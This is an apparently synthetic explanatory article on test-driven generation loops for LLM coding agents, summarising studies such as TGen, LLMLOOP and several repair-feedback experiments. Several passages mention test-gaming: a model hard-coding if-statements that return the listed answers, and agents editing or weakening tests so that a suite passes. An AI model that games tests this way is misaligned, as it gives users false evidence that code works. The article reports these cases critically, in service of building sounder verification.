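# Test-driven generation loops for LLM coding agents

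## What is a test-driven generation loop?

A test-driven generation loop is a way to get working software from a large language model. The model writes a program, and a script runs a set of tests on it. If any test fails, the script sends the error output back to the model and prompts it for a new version. The cycle repeats until the tests pass or the loop reaches a limit. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both have commands for working this way.

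The technique takes its name and much of its logic from test-driven development, which some programmers were practising by the mid-1990s.

### Tests, errors and coding agents

A unit test is a short piece of code that checks one small part of a program. It sets up some starting values, runs the function in question and compares the actual output with the expected output. The comparison is an assertion: a line that raises an error if a stated condition is false. For a function that adds two numbers, a test in the language Python could look like this:

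```python
def test_two_positives():
    assert add(2, 3) == 5
```

If `add(2, 3)` returns 6, the assertion fails, and the testing tool prints the failing line and the wrong value. A collection of such tests is a test suite.

Code can also fail before any assertion runs. In many languages, a compiler must translate the source code before the machine can run it. If the code breaks the rules of the language, for instance by leaving out a bracket or putting text where a number belongs, the compiler rejects it and prints a compiler error. In test-driven development, "Not compiling counts as 'failing'", according to the Old Dominion University course notes *Test-Driven Development*. But compiling doesn't count as passing, since an `add` function that subtracts will still compile.

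A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop, reading the output of each command. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's version works. The agent software sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. Each model call or tool call is one step, and a single user request can take hundreds of steps.

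### Test-driven development among people

Kent Beck's *Canon TDD* describes the human version in five steps. The programmer lists the situations the new code should handle, turns exactly one of them into a runnable test, and changes the code until that test and all the earlier ones pass. The programmer then optionally tidies the code's internal design (refactoring) and moves on to the next item on the list. The usual shorthand is "red, green, refactor", where red means a failing test and green means a passing one.

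Willison recommends watching the test fail first in *Red/green TDD*, because a test that passes before the new code exists cannot be checking that code.

The steps are meant to be tiny. *LLM4TDD* (Piya and Sullivan, 2023) illustrates this with a calculator. The first test checks that 2 plus 3 makes 5, and the least code that passes it is a function that returns 5 whatever its inputs. A second test, that −2 plus 3 makes 1, forces the programmer to write real addition. A person who knows what addition is would go on to the second test, but an automatic loop given only the first would stop there and report that it had finished.

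Beck also warns against making tests pass by deleting their assertions, or by copying the program's output into the test as the expected answer, which makes the test pass even if the output is wrong.

Beck wrote SUnit, a testing framework for the language Smalltalk, in 1994, and demonstrated test-driven development to a fellow programmer at a conference in Austin in October 1995. His book on it came out in 2003, and by about 2006, according to the Agile Alliance, the method was a fairly mature discipline. People still wrote both the tests and the code. In 2023, Piya and Sullivan's LLM4TDD had ChatGPT write the code while a person wrote the tests. Other researchers automated the exchange with systems such as TGen, which feeds failed tests back to the model. Agents such as Claude Code and the Codex command-line tool, which followed in 2025, run the tests themselves. By September 2026, *Test-Driven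 Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) had collected 87 research and supporting records on the subject. Few of the systems it describes follow Beck's cycle exactly, and many keep the failing test and the revision but leave out the refactoring.

### The loop and its exits

Stripped of detail, the loop looks like this:

```
prompt       = task + tests
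attempts     = 0
last_program = none

repeat:
    program  = model(prompt)               # generator
    result   = run_tests(program)          # test gate
    attempts = attempts + 1                # attempt counter

    if result.all_passed:         stop: accept the program
    if attempts == limit:         stop: budget spent
    if program == last_program:   stop: no progress

    last_program = program
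    prompt = task + tests + program + result.errors   # feedback prompt
```

The generator is the language model. The test gate is the rule that the loop accepts code only if a given test suite runs and passes; a suite that crashes while loading has not passed. The loop uses the feedback prompt to report failures to the model. The counter tracks attempts, each of which is one complete candidate program followed by one run of the tests. In a bare loop like this one, an attempt takes one model call. A coding agent may take dozens of steps, such as opening files and trying commands, before it has a candidate to test, so the limit, or attempt budget, can also count steps, money, time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

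The third exit, no progress, exists because models get stuck. Piya and Sullivan took 70 exercises from LeetCode, a website of programming problems, and fed ChatGPT one test at a time, pasting its code into an editor and reporting any failures back. On 27 of the 70, ChatGPT at some point kept proposing the same faulty code with trivial changes. They first pointed out that the code had not changed, then hinted at which data structures to use. If the repetition continued more than three times after that, they gave up, reasoning that any further hint would amount to writing the program themselves. This happened on five problems. On 23 problems, ChatGPT's new code passed the newest test but broke an older one, which is a good reason to run the whole suite every time.

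Commercial tools have similar stopping conditions. In Claude Code, a user can type `/goal` followed by a condition, such as all tests passing, and the agent keeps working towards it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the run can end when a second model judges that the condition has been met or is impossible to meet. The software also halts the run if the agent goes several turns without using a tool. The user can set a budget by adding a clause like "stop after 20 turns".

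### The smallest working example

David Winterbottom's *An LLM TDD loop* (2024) implements the loop as a short Bash script. The user supplies a file of Python tests and a name for the program file. The script uses pytest, a standard Python testing tool, and a small command-line utility for calling a language model. Winterbottom's examples use GPT-4o.

The script uses two prompts. The first is "Write a Python module that will make these tests pass", and the script sends it with the test file, which is the only specification of the task. The prompt also includes a few lines of conventions that tell the model to return only code, because the script saves the reply straight into a file and runs it.

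The retry prompt is even shorter: "Tests are failing with this output. Try again." The script sends it with the tests, the conventions and everything pytest printed. It also continues the same conversation, so the model can still see its failed program, and each retry is an attempt to repair it. The alternative is to start fresh by giving the model the original task again without showing it the failed program.

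The stopping condition is one line of shell code that runs pytest and checks its exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. Zero means every test passed, so the script prints a tick and stops. Before each test run, the script waits for a keypress so that a person can review the code before running it.

Winterbottom set the limit at four attempts, but because of a small bug the script makes only three, by the definition of an attempt given above. It writes version one and then loops three times, each time testing the current version and, if the test fails, writing the next. After the third failure, it writes version four, exits the loop without testing that version, and reports that it failed after four attempts. If version four were correct, the user would have a working program in the file and a failure message on the screen.

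Winterbottom tried the script on an easy test suite, which a simple addition function satisfies, and GPT-4o passed at once. He also tried seemingly contradictory tests that he labelled "impossible". GPT-4o passed those on its third version, the last one the script would have tested, with what he calls "a ridiculous solution".

### Where the verdict comes from

A test-driven generation loop relies on running the code rather than on the model's opinion of whether it works. Running the code shows what happens on the tested inputs, and the model's confidence has no effect on pytest's exit code. Willison writes that code nobody has executed works in production only by "pure luck". Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code says that when an agent has no check to run, the only signal that the work is finished is that it looks finished, and the user has to find every mistake by hand.

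An agent does not get this grounding automatically. In Bolin's account, the loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, so by default the model decides when it is done, even if it hasn't run a single test. Someone has to add a check. In Claude Code, a Stop hook can run a script whenever the agent tries to end its turn and block the ending until the script succeeds, though Claude Code ends the turn anyway after eight blocks in a row. The `/goal` command is a weaker check because its second model reads the conversation but runs nothing. It can judge only the test output the agent has put there, which may cover only part of the suite. For a condition as mechanical as "the tests pass", the hook is the better check.

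Even a loop that requires code to pass every test can accept wrong code if the tests miss the error. Of Piya and Sullivan's 70 problems, 62 ended with code that LeetCode accepted. Three more ended with code that passed every test the researchers had written but failed LeetCode's own suite. These three are false passes, meaning wrong code that passes the supplied tests, which are the tests the loop runs and whose results it reports to the model. The researchers caught them only because LeetCode's tests were held out, or kept from the model and used for a final check. A faulty suite can also produce a false fail by rejecting correct code, and the loop will then push the model to break a correct program.

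False passes are easy to produce because many different programs satisfy the same few examples. One LeetCode exercise asks for the largest number of chunks a list can be cut into so that sorting each chunk sorts the whole list. In the first test, the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 should give 1, and ChatGPT interpreted the task as finding the smallest number in the list, which is also 1. After a second test, in which 2, 1, 3, 4, 4 should give 4, it switched to counting the distinct values, and it kept that interpretation even after a third test contradicted it. When the researchers described the tests in plain words instead of code, ChatGPT often wrote a chain of if-statements that returned the listed answer for each listed input, which passes the tests without solving the task.

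### Who writes the tests

Much depends on where the tests come from. Birgitta Böckeler's *TDD inside the agent loop* (2026) describes three arrangements. In the first, a person writes the tests, or at least the scenarios behind them, and the model writes the implementation, as in LLM4TDD and Winterbottom's script. In the second, the model writes a failing test, and a person confirms that it tests the wanted behaviour before the model writes the code. In the third, the agent writes both the tests and the code inside its own loop, with an instruction to write failing tests first. Böckeler considers this fully automatic arrangement by far the most common today, though she found no clear gain in quality from the test-first instruction in her own small trial.

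Without a person in the loop, a passing test suite is weaker evidence that the code is correct. If a model misreads the task, it can write the same mistake into both the tests and the code, and the tests will still pass. The initial failing test is also less informative. Böckeler notes that when the agent both writes the test and watches it fail, the red result shows that something failed, but nobody has checked that it failed for the right reason.

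"The model wrote the tests" can mean different things, so Liang and colleagues recommend recording separately who proposed the inputs and who decided the expected outputs. For example, when a model translates an old program into a new language, it can make up the inputs and run the old program to get the expected outputs. Such tests deserve more trust than ones where the model supplied both, because the expected outputs don't depend on the model's judgment.

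It also matters who can change the tests once work has begun. Winterbottom's script never writes to the test file, so GPT-4o could make the tests pass only by changing the program. An agent with ordinary access to a project can edit the tests as freely as the code, and if the suite passes after such an edit, the tests may have become more accurate or just easier to pass. Anthropic advises that a `/goal` condition name the things that must not change along the way, and gives the example of a ban on modifying other test files.

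## How does a complete loop run, and how much does each part add?

In *Test-Driven Development for Code Generation*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) asked whether a language model solves more programming problems when it gets tests along with the description. They built a complete loop called TGen at the University of Waterloo, ran it on 1,663 problems and recorded how much of the loop each problem needed. They presented the work in October 2024 at ASE, a software engineering conference, as *Test-Driven Development and LLM-based Code Generation*.

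Mathews and Nagappan ran TGen mainly with the November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and repeated part of the work with Meta's Llama 3 70B. Newer models solve far more of these problems without help, so the raw scores are a poor guide to current tools. The more lasting result is how the gains divided between the parts of the loop.

### One problem's route through TGen

TGen has three parts. The coder is a language model that writes the program. The verifier is ordinary software that runs the supplied tests and records what failed. The remediation agent is the same language model with a different prompt. It reads the failure and advises the coder on how to fix the program, but it may not change the tests.

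Suppose the task is to average two numbers, and the coder writes `(a + b) // 2`, which drops the fraction in Python. A test that expects 2.5 for the inputs 2 and 3 fails because the function returns 2. The verifier passes this failure to the remediation agent, which might point out that `//` is integer division and that the task calls for `/`. The coder uses that advice to write a new version, and the verifier runs the tests again. The mistakes TGen actually repaired included mix-ups between integer and floating-point division.

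Unlike Winterbottom's script, TGen puts a diagnosis between the test output and the coder, which costs an extra model call for every repair.

The loop stops after five repairs, or earlier if the same failure comes back three times. The second limit serves the same purpose as the bare loop's no-progress exit, but it compares failures instead of programs, so it would also catch the trivially altered code that Piya and Sullivan kept getting from ChatGPT.

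The remediation agent sees only the current round. Mathews and Nagappan left out the history to keep the prompt short enough for the models, so the agent had no record of the advice it had already given. The advice sometimes misled the coder. Often the coder carried out only part of it, and the same error returned.

### What each part added

The problems came from three collections. Google's MBPP supplied 399 short Python exercises and OpenAI's HumanEval supplied 164, each solved by writing a single function. The other 1,100 came from CodeChef, a programming contest website, and require a whole program that reads its input and prints its answer in an exact format.

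Mathews and Nagappan sorted each problem by the least help the model needed to solve it: the description alone, the description plus the supplied tests, or the repair loop on top of both. They then checked the programs against held-out tests. For MBPP and HumanEval, they used EvalPlus, which has 35 times as many tests as the original MBPP suite and 80 times as many as the original HumanEval suite. For CodeChef, they submitted the programs to the site's own judge. The table gives the running total of problems solved on these held-out tests, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

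| Model and problems | Description only | Tests shown as well | Failures also fed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, MBPP (399) | 278 (69.67%) | 329 (82.45%) | 350 (87.71%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, HumanEval (164) | 129 (78.66%) | 144 (87.81%) | 153 (93.30%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CodeChef (1,100) | 253 (23.00%) | 287 (26.09%) | 333 (30.27%) |
| Llama 3 70B, MBPP (399) | 185 (46.37%) | 303 (75.94%) | 339 (84.96%) |
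| Llama 3 70B, HumanEval (164) | 102 (62.20%) | 124 (75.61%) | 138 (84.15%) |

Showing GPT-4 Turbo the tests accounts for 51 of the 72 extra solutions on MBPP and 15 of the 24 on HumanEval. It also takes less compute than repair, since it only lengthens the prompt, while each repair needs more model calls and another test run.

The paper reports the gain from repair inconsistently. Its text gives 2.8% on MBPP and 3% on HumanEval, about half of what its table implies. But the text also gives the gains as 21 and 9 problems, which are 5.3% of 399 and 5.5% of 164. These counts agree with the table, so they are safer to use.

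On CodeChef, repair added 46 problems, more than the 34 added by seeing the tests. Mathews and Nagappan think the strict handling of input and output is a likely reason. A program with sound logic can fail every test because it prints its answer in the wrong format, and that mistake is fairly easy to spot in a failure report.

Llama 3 gained much more from the loop than GPT-4 Turbo did. On MBPP, it solved 93 fewer problems than GPT-4 Turbo at the start and 11 fewer by the end. Most of the gap closed when Llama 3 was given the tests, before any repair.

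The tests helped partly by giving the model information about the task. In several MBPP problems, GPT-4 Turbo's first program had the right logic but the wrong function signature (the function's name and the inputs it takes). A test calls the function by name, so a model that can read the test gets the signature right. Other tests made clear which formula the exercise wanted, what type of value to return, or how to handle an unusual input. Mathews and Nagappan remark that vagueness is a bigger problem in MBPP than complexity. For the description-only runs, they also removed any sample tests from the descriptions, which may partly explain why GPT-4 Turbo scored about 5% below its published results in those runs. A fuller description would probably have produced some of the same gain.

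### Later attempts to separate the parts

In their survey, Liang and colleagues warn that simply comparing scores with and without tests mixes several effects. With tests, the model has more information, but it may also get more computation, a choice between several candidate programs, and feedback on its failures. TGen's figures have this problem. They count any problem solved from the description alone as solved in the later stages too, so those stages can only raise the total, and the figures miss problems that the model would solve without tests but fail with them. They also credit the later stages with problems that a second try alone might have solved.

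Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner design in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*. They tested four Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 31 Python tasks, each requiring a program that works and resists a particular attack. A program counted as a success only if it passed held-out tests of both function and security. To measure the effect of showing tests to the model, they compared programs written with and without them. To measure the effect of feedback, they saved the first draft and had the loop revise that same draft, so that a lucky first draft could not be mistaken for a successful repair.

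Showing the model the tests raised the success rate in seven of nine pairings of a model with a benchmark and lowered it in two, for an average gain of 19.3 percentage points. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one benchmark, more programs worked with the tests shown, but the share that resisted the attacks fell from 74.5% to 56.4%. TGen's way of counting would not have revealed a loss like that.

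Feedback from failed tests also helped. Of 465 first drafts that the model wrote without seeing the tests, 252 failed a supplied test and went back for revision. With one format of error message, 80 drafts went from failing the held-out tests to passing them, and none went from passing to failing. Starting again from scratch might also have fixed some of those 80. The study used few tasks, and no difference between methods was statistically significant.

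The study's results also show that the two parts overlap. On the two benchmarks where the researchers ran both versions, feedback rescued 36 of 330 drafts written without seeing the tests, but only 18 of 330 written with the tests in view. Reading a test can teach a model what it would otherwise learn by failing that test. TGen showed the tests first and fed back failures second, so any gain that either part could have produced was counted under showing the tests. Its 51 and 21 on MBPP therefore measure what each part added in that order, and the split would probably be different if the tests were withheld until something failed.

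The closest successor to TGen works on whole classes, which are groups of functions (called methods) that share data and call one another. In *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) had eight models write 100 Python classes. The model first planned the order of the methods so that each would exist before another called it. It then wrote one method at a time with that method's tests in view, and could repair each one up to three times. On held-out tests, this produced between 12 and 26 more fully correct classes out of 100 than the best of three ways of writing the class without tests.

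With the open model gpt-oss-120B, only 15 of the 412 methods needed repair, and they belonged to 12 classes. The number of correct classes rose from 45 to 71, so repair can explain at most 12 of the 26 extra classes. The other 14 or more could have come from the tests in the prompt, the planned order or writing one method at a time, since the experiment changed all three at once.

Neither study shows that weaker models generally gain the most, although Llama 3's results might suggest it. The smallest model in the class experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, needed repairs on 98 methods and gained 13 classes, fewer than most of the larger models did.

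### What repair fixed and what it left

Of the 30 problems that TGen repaired with GPT-4 Turbo, 26 took one or two rounds. On MBPP, the first repair solved 11 problems, the second 7, the third 2 and the fourth 1. The fifth solved none, although a few problems got that far. On HumanEval, the first repair solved 7 problems, and the second and third solved one each. Some decline is expected because each round leaves fewer and harder problems for the next, and results from one older model aren't enough to decide how many attempts are worth allowing.

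According to Mathews and Nagappan, the first repair usually addressed mistakes that were obvious from the crash report, such as a missing import or type conversion. Second repairs addressed deeper problems, such as the stopping condition of a recursive function (one that calls itself) or the handling of an empty list.

They also went through the problems that stayed unsolved and found five recurring kinds:

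- GPT-4 Turbo had misunderstood the core logic or the requirements, and kept the misunderstanding through every repair.
- The program could not cope with particular data, such as empty arrays, negative numbers, nested lists or tuples (Python's fixed lists).
- The logic stayed wrong despite the advice, as in exercises on rotating binary strings and counting differing bits.
- The model misread the input or output format, or lost track of several conditions at once, as in a date-checking exercise.
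- The program was too slow or too complicated and ran out of time on large inputs.

A couple of other failures came from the verifier or its environment, not the code. Mathews and Nagappan excluded them, but a loop running in practice would have used its repair attempts on them.

Errors involving edge cases and data types appear among both the repaired and the unsolved mistakes, so the type of bug doesn't reliably predict whether another round will help. A misunderstanding of the task suggests more clearly that it won't. The remediation agent is the same model given the same description, and with no record of earlier rounds it is likely to repeat the misunderstanding each time.

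### The number of tests and the difficulty of the problem

To find out how many tests the model should see, Mathews and Nagappan turned off the repair loop and gave GPT-4 Turbo the same problems repeatedly, adding one test each time. They used the 398 MBPP problems with at least three tests and the 143 HumanEval problems with at least four. More tests generally led to more correct programs. The improvement on HumanEval hadn't levelled off by the last test added, while the curve for MBPP was already starting to turn down at three tests.

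Adding a test sometimes made GPT-4 Turbo fail a problem it had previously solved. Mathews and Nagappan suggest that the model may overlook material in the middle of a long prompt, a weakness that other researchers had reported. They also point out that later tests often added little coverage. The first test alone ran every line of the sample solution in 92.4% of the MBPP problems and 75% of the HumanEval ones. Running every line is a weak check, though, since a line can work for one input and fail for another. They hypothesize that variety among the tests helps.

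Mathews and Nagappan used CodeChef problems to show the effect of difficulty, taking the 100 most popular from each of the site's 11 difficulty levels. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate dropped sharply as the levels rose. Seeing the tests helped at every level, while repair helped most on problems of medium difficulty. The hardest problems mostly stayed unsolved whatever the model was shown. This makes sense if repair works only when the program is already nearly right. The model seldom needs the loop to solve an easy problem, and on a very hard one the error report concerns a program built on the wrong idea.

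### The CodeChef gap

The CodeChef results look much better on the supplied tests than on the held-out ones. GPT-4 Turbo passed the supplied tests on 581 of 1,100 problems: 393 from the description alone, 85 more after seeing the tests and another 103 through repair. The site's judge accepted 30.27% of the 1,100, or about 333. So roughly 248 programs, 43% of those TGen would have reported as finished, passed the supplied tests but failed the held-out ones.

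| How GPT-4 Turbo got there (CodeChef) | Passed supplied tests | Passed held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 393 | 253 |
| Tests shown | 85 | 34 |
| Failures fed back | 103 | 46 |
| Total | 581 | 333 |

The gains from the later stages shrank most on the held-out tests. For programs written from the description alone, the number of problems solved on the held-out tests was 64% of the number solved on the supplied tests. That figure was 40% for the group that needed to see the tests and 45% for the group that needed repair. Those two groups also contain harder problems, so the comparison doesn't prove that tests or feedback made the code less reliable. But the supplied tests overstated the gain from the two later stages, showing 188 extra problems solved, compared with about 80 on the held-out tests.

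The security study by Liang and colleagues shows a similar pattern. Among programs that passed every supplied test, 5.6% of those written from the requirement alone failed the held-out tests, compared with 18.8% of those written with the tests in view. The second group was also larger (389 programs against 213) and probably included harder cases.

On MBPP, the programs GPT-4 Turbo wrote from the problem description alone passed the supplied tests 80.5% of the time and the held-out tests 69.67% of the time. This gap is much smaller than the one on CodeChef. On HumanEval, the two rates were 82.3% and 78.66%.

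Some of the CodeChef false passes gave no wrong answers. Mathews and Nagappan describe 49 of the programs that failed the judge's tests. Of these, 25 exceeded the time limit, 16 earned partial acceptance, six crashed and two caused errors in the judge itself. A slow program can still pass a small example, so a loop that runs only small examples will accept it.

The loop stops as soon as the supplied tests pass, so more repairs would not have closed this gap. In the security study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given the tests and wrote 55 programs for one benchmark. All 55 passed those tests on the first try, so the repair loop never started, but 18.2% failed the held-out tests.

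## Which error messages help a model fix its code?

When a supplied test fails, the error output is the only new information the model gets before its next attempt. Some messages nearly identify the fix, while others show only a wrong answer, and the model has to find the cause.

### Three attempts at one function

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. That is the middle value once the list is in order, or the mean of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The file `test_median.py` holds two supplied tests:

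```python
from median import median

def test_odd():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2

def test_even():
    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

The model's first program, saved as `median.py`, is this:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    middle = floor(len(ordered) / 2)
    return ordered[middle]
```

The loop runs pytest, set to stop at the first failure and print a short report. It then sends back the task, the tests, the program and this text:

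```
test_median.py:4: in test_odd
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
median.py:3: in median
    middle = floor(len(ordered) / 2)
E   NameError: name 'floor' is not defined
```

The message contains the file, the line and the missing name. `floor` belongs to Python's `math` module, so one import line fixes the crash. But the program also doesn't apply the rule for even lengths, and the message doesn't show this error because the program crashed before it could return a wrong answer.

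The second program adds `from math import floor` at the top. The first test now passes, and the loop sends back the failure of the second:

```
test_median.py:7: in test_even
    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
E   assert 3 == 2.5
E    +  where 3 = median([4, 1, 3, 2])
```

Now the model has the input, the expected output and the actual output, but the message doesn't show which line of `median.py` is wrong, since no line crashed. The mean of all four numbers also happens to be 2.5, so a program that averages every even-length list would pass, and only the task description shows that this is wrong.

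The third program takes the mean of the two middle values when the length is even:

```python
from math import floor

def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    middle = floor(len(ordered) / 2)
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 0:
        return (ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]) / 2
    return ordered[middle]
```

Pytest prints `2 passed`, and the loop stops without sending anything back. The function still crashes on an empty list, which neither test tries.

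Pytest adds the line with the actual value, `where 3 = median(...)`, as its documentation page *How to write and report assertions in tests* shows. Plain Python reports where the assertion failed, but not the value the function returned.

### Why the compiler goes first

In Java, the compiler would have rejected the missing name before any test could run. Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *LLMLOOP*, describe a Java system with five stages, each a small loop of its own:

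1. Compilation: the system compiles the code and sends back the location and type of each error.
2. Supplied tests: it runs the tests and sends back each failing one with its stack trace, the chain of function calls that led to the failure. It assumes the tests are right, so the model may change only the code.
3. Static analysis: a tool called PMD searches the code, without running it, for common flaws such as unused variables.
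4. Test generation: the model or a search tool called EvoSuite writes more tests. If a model-written test fails, the model may change the code, the test or both.
5. Mutation testing: a tool called PIT plants small errors in the code and reruns the generated tests. If they still pass, the model gets the details of the missed error and improves the tests.

The stages run in this order because each depends on the one before it. Tests can't run on code that doesn't compile, and mutation testing is uninformative unless the tests pass on the original code. Any repair can break the build, so the system returns to stage 1 after every change. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) found that some of GPT-4o-mini's fixes for logic errors in Java code stopped it from compiling.

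Ravi and colleagues ran their system with GPT-4o-mini ten times on the Java version of each of the 164 HumanEval problems and scored the programs on held-out tests.

| After this stage | Problems solved, average of ten runs |
|---|---|
| First draft, no feedback | 117.5 |
| Compilation | 125.3 |
| Supplied tests | 130.4 |
| Static analysis | 130.5 |
| Model-written tests and mutation testing | 132.5 |
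| EvoSuite tests and mutation testing | 132.6 |

Compilation produced roughly half of the total gain. Static analysis added almost nothing, which is unsurprising because fixes such as removing an unused variable don't change what a program returns. EvoSuite's tests couldn't have exposed a wrong answer either, because the tool uses whatever the current code returns as the expected output.

Compiler messages mainly help with compilation failures, though. In *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark covering several programming languages, they reduced those failures but had little effect on crashes, timeouts and wrong outputs.

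### Which errors models manage to repair

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, April 2026) measured how often models recover from each kind of error. Seven models attempted the 164 HumanEval problems and 257 from a cleaned-up version of MBPP. Each model wrote a program from the function signature and description, without seeing the tests. If the program failed, the model got the problem again with its latest program and the error message, and could make up to four repairs.

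| Model | HumanEval, first attempt | HumanEval, within five | MBPP, first attempt | MBPP, within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 76.8% | 55.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 93.3% | 67.7% | 90.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 89.6% | 65.4% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 93.9% | 72.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.7% | 70.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 96.3% | 63.8% | 93.8% |
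| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 90.2% | 66.5% | 92.2% |

Every model improved on both sets, mostly in the first two repairs. On HumanEval, the models together repaired about 77% of name errors, 66% of syntax errors and 45% of assertion errors. Assertion errors were the hardest kind to repair and also the most common first failure for every model.

The worked example suggests that this is because a name error identifies the undefined name, while an assertion error shows that a check failed but not what caused the failure. Some models repeated the same type of error. On one problem, Llama 3.1 8B produced five programs in a row with assertion errors. Others switched back and forth between types. Maverick's five attempts at another problem ended in an assertion error, a name error, two more assertion errors and a timeout.

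On MBPP, the models repaired about 63% of assertion errors. Arimbur attributes this to the problems being shorter, which makes the mistakes easier to find. Mathews and Nagappan found that MBPP descriptions are often vague, so another reason may be that a failed test gave the models their first clear statement of what the exercise required.

Two features of the study make repair look better than it was. The same tests produced the feedback and the final score, so false passes counted as successes, and TGen's CodeChef results show how common those can be. Some of the repaired errors came from the experiment's own software. The script that extracted programs sometimes mixed Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning into its code, which lowered the model's first-attempt score and left more to repair. When Arimbur switched on Qwen3's reasoning mode, its first-attempt score fell from 87.8% to 75.0% for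 the same reason, and its gain from repair rose from 4.9 to 14.0 points.

### Reasoning models get more from a wrong answer

Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, compared two reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, with two that answer directly. They allowed each model ten attempts, in Python and in Java, at each of the 32 LeetCode problems that the four models had failed most often. For a wrong answer, the feedback included one failing input with the expected and actual outputs.

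The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, kept solving more problems with further attempts, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini often levelled off after one or two. The difference was clearest for wrong answers. In Python, DeepSeek-R1 fixed 60% of them and o4-mini 52%, against 29% for DeepSeek-V3 and 24% for GPT-4.1-mini. Zhang and Kothari counted an error as fixed if the next program passed more test cases than the previous one, even if it still failed some, so these rates aren't comparable with Arimbur's.

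In one such repair, o4-mini had to find the minimum cost of making all the numbers in a list equal. Its first program returned 122 instead of 118 because it checked too few possible target values, so the model added more. The second program returned 144 instead of 90 on another test. The model widened the search again, and the third program passed every test.

The study probably overstates the advantage somewhat. Zhang and Kothari tuned one sampling setting on DeepSeek-R1 and used it for the other models that accept such settings. DeepSeek-R1 also solved none of the 32 problems at first, although it beat DeepSeek-V3 on the full set of 450, so part of its later improvement may have come simply from getting another try.

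Across all four models, the repair rate depended heavily on the type of error. The models fixed 15 of 17 compiler errors and 24 of 29 Python crashes, but only 4 of 17 Java crashes, about a third of wrong answers and a fifth of programs that ran too slowly. The message for a slow program was just an instruction to make the algorithm faster, and it didn't identify the slow part. On one Java problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten programs in a row that ran out of time.

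### Explaining the code before fixing it

A way to get some reasoning with fewer resources is to ask for it in the repair prompt. The idea goes back to *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The paper adapts rubber duck debugging, in which a programmer finds a bug by explaining the code line by line to a toy duck. Here the model explains its own program, and the explanation becomes part of the feedback. In a variant, the model writes out its prediction of what each line does when the program runs.

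They compared several kinds of feedback on 500 MBPP exercises, with one test visible and two held out, and on 560 functions to translate from C++ to Python, with all ten tests visible. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Feedback to GPT-4 | MBPP | C++ to Python |
|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 72.8% | 77.3% |
| Bare notice that the code is wrong | 78.8% | 80.9% |
| Test results | 80.6% | 88.8% |
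| Test results and an explanation of the code | 80.4% | 90.4% |
| Test results and an imagined run | 80.2% | 89.5% |

Once GPT-4 had the test results, explaining the code made little difference. The three other models gained two points at most. Explanation helped Codex, an older OpenAI model, more on a set of database queries that had no tests, raising its score from 81.3% to 84.1%, while the bare notice had changed nothing.

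Arimbur found larger gains with newer models by asking them to explain the bug instead of the code. The minimal prompt gave the error and asked for a corrected function. A second prompt asked for one or two sentences about the bug first. The chain-of-thought prompt asked the model to work through what the error shows, what caused it and how to fix it. The table gives the share of HumanEval problems solved after up to two repairs, with the gain over the same run's first attempt in brackets.

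| Model | Minimal | Explain, then fix | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6% (+9.8) | 76.2% (+10.4) | 77.4% (+11.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.8% (+6.7) | 93.9% (+11.0) | 96.3% (+12.2) |
| Llama 4 Scout | no result | 87.2% (+9.1) | 89.6% (+10.4) |
| Qwen3 32B | 91.5% (+3.7) | 94.5% (+6.1) | 97.0% (+7.3) |

The chain-of-thought prompt scored highest for all four models, but each figure comes from a single run, and results varied between runs. Llama 3.3 70B reached 90.9% after two repairs in Arimbur's main experiment, about three points above the 87.8% it reached here with the same minimal prompt.

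Lalonde and colleagues found no such benefit when GPT-4o-mini repaired 50 faulty Java programs. It fixed 42 with a chain-of-thought prompt and 43 with the ordinary one, and each successful repair cost about 2.4 times as much with the chain-of-thought prompt. That prompt is worth trying with a model that doesn't reason by default, but these results don't justify making it standard.

### What the message adds to "try again"

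In Chen and colleagues' MBPP results, a bare notice that the code was wrong produced much of the gain, raising GPT-4's score by 6.0 points, compared with 7.8 for the full test results. The details mattered far more on translation, where the gains were 3.6 and 11.5 points respectively. The loop still had to run the tests to decide when to send the bare notice. When GPT-4 judged its own translations without running tests, its score never exceeded 78.4% with any form of feedback.

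Lalonde and colleagues made a similar comparison on 394 faulty Python programs, repeating part of an earlier study called FeedbackEval. With one repair each, the models fixed these shares:

| Feedback | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Pytest output | 60.4% | 66.6% |
| Bare notice | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Static analysis report | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Advice from GPT-4o-mini posing as an expert | 50.2% | 56.0% |

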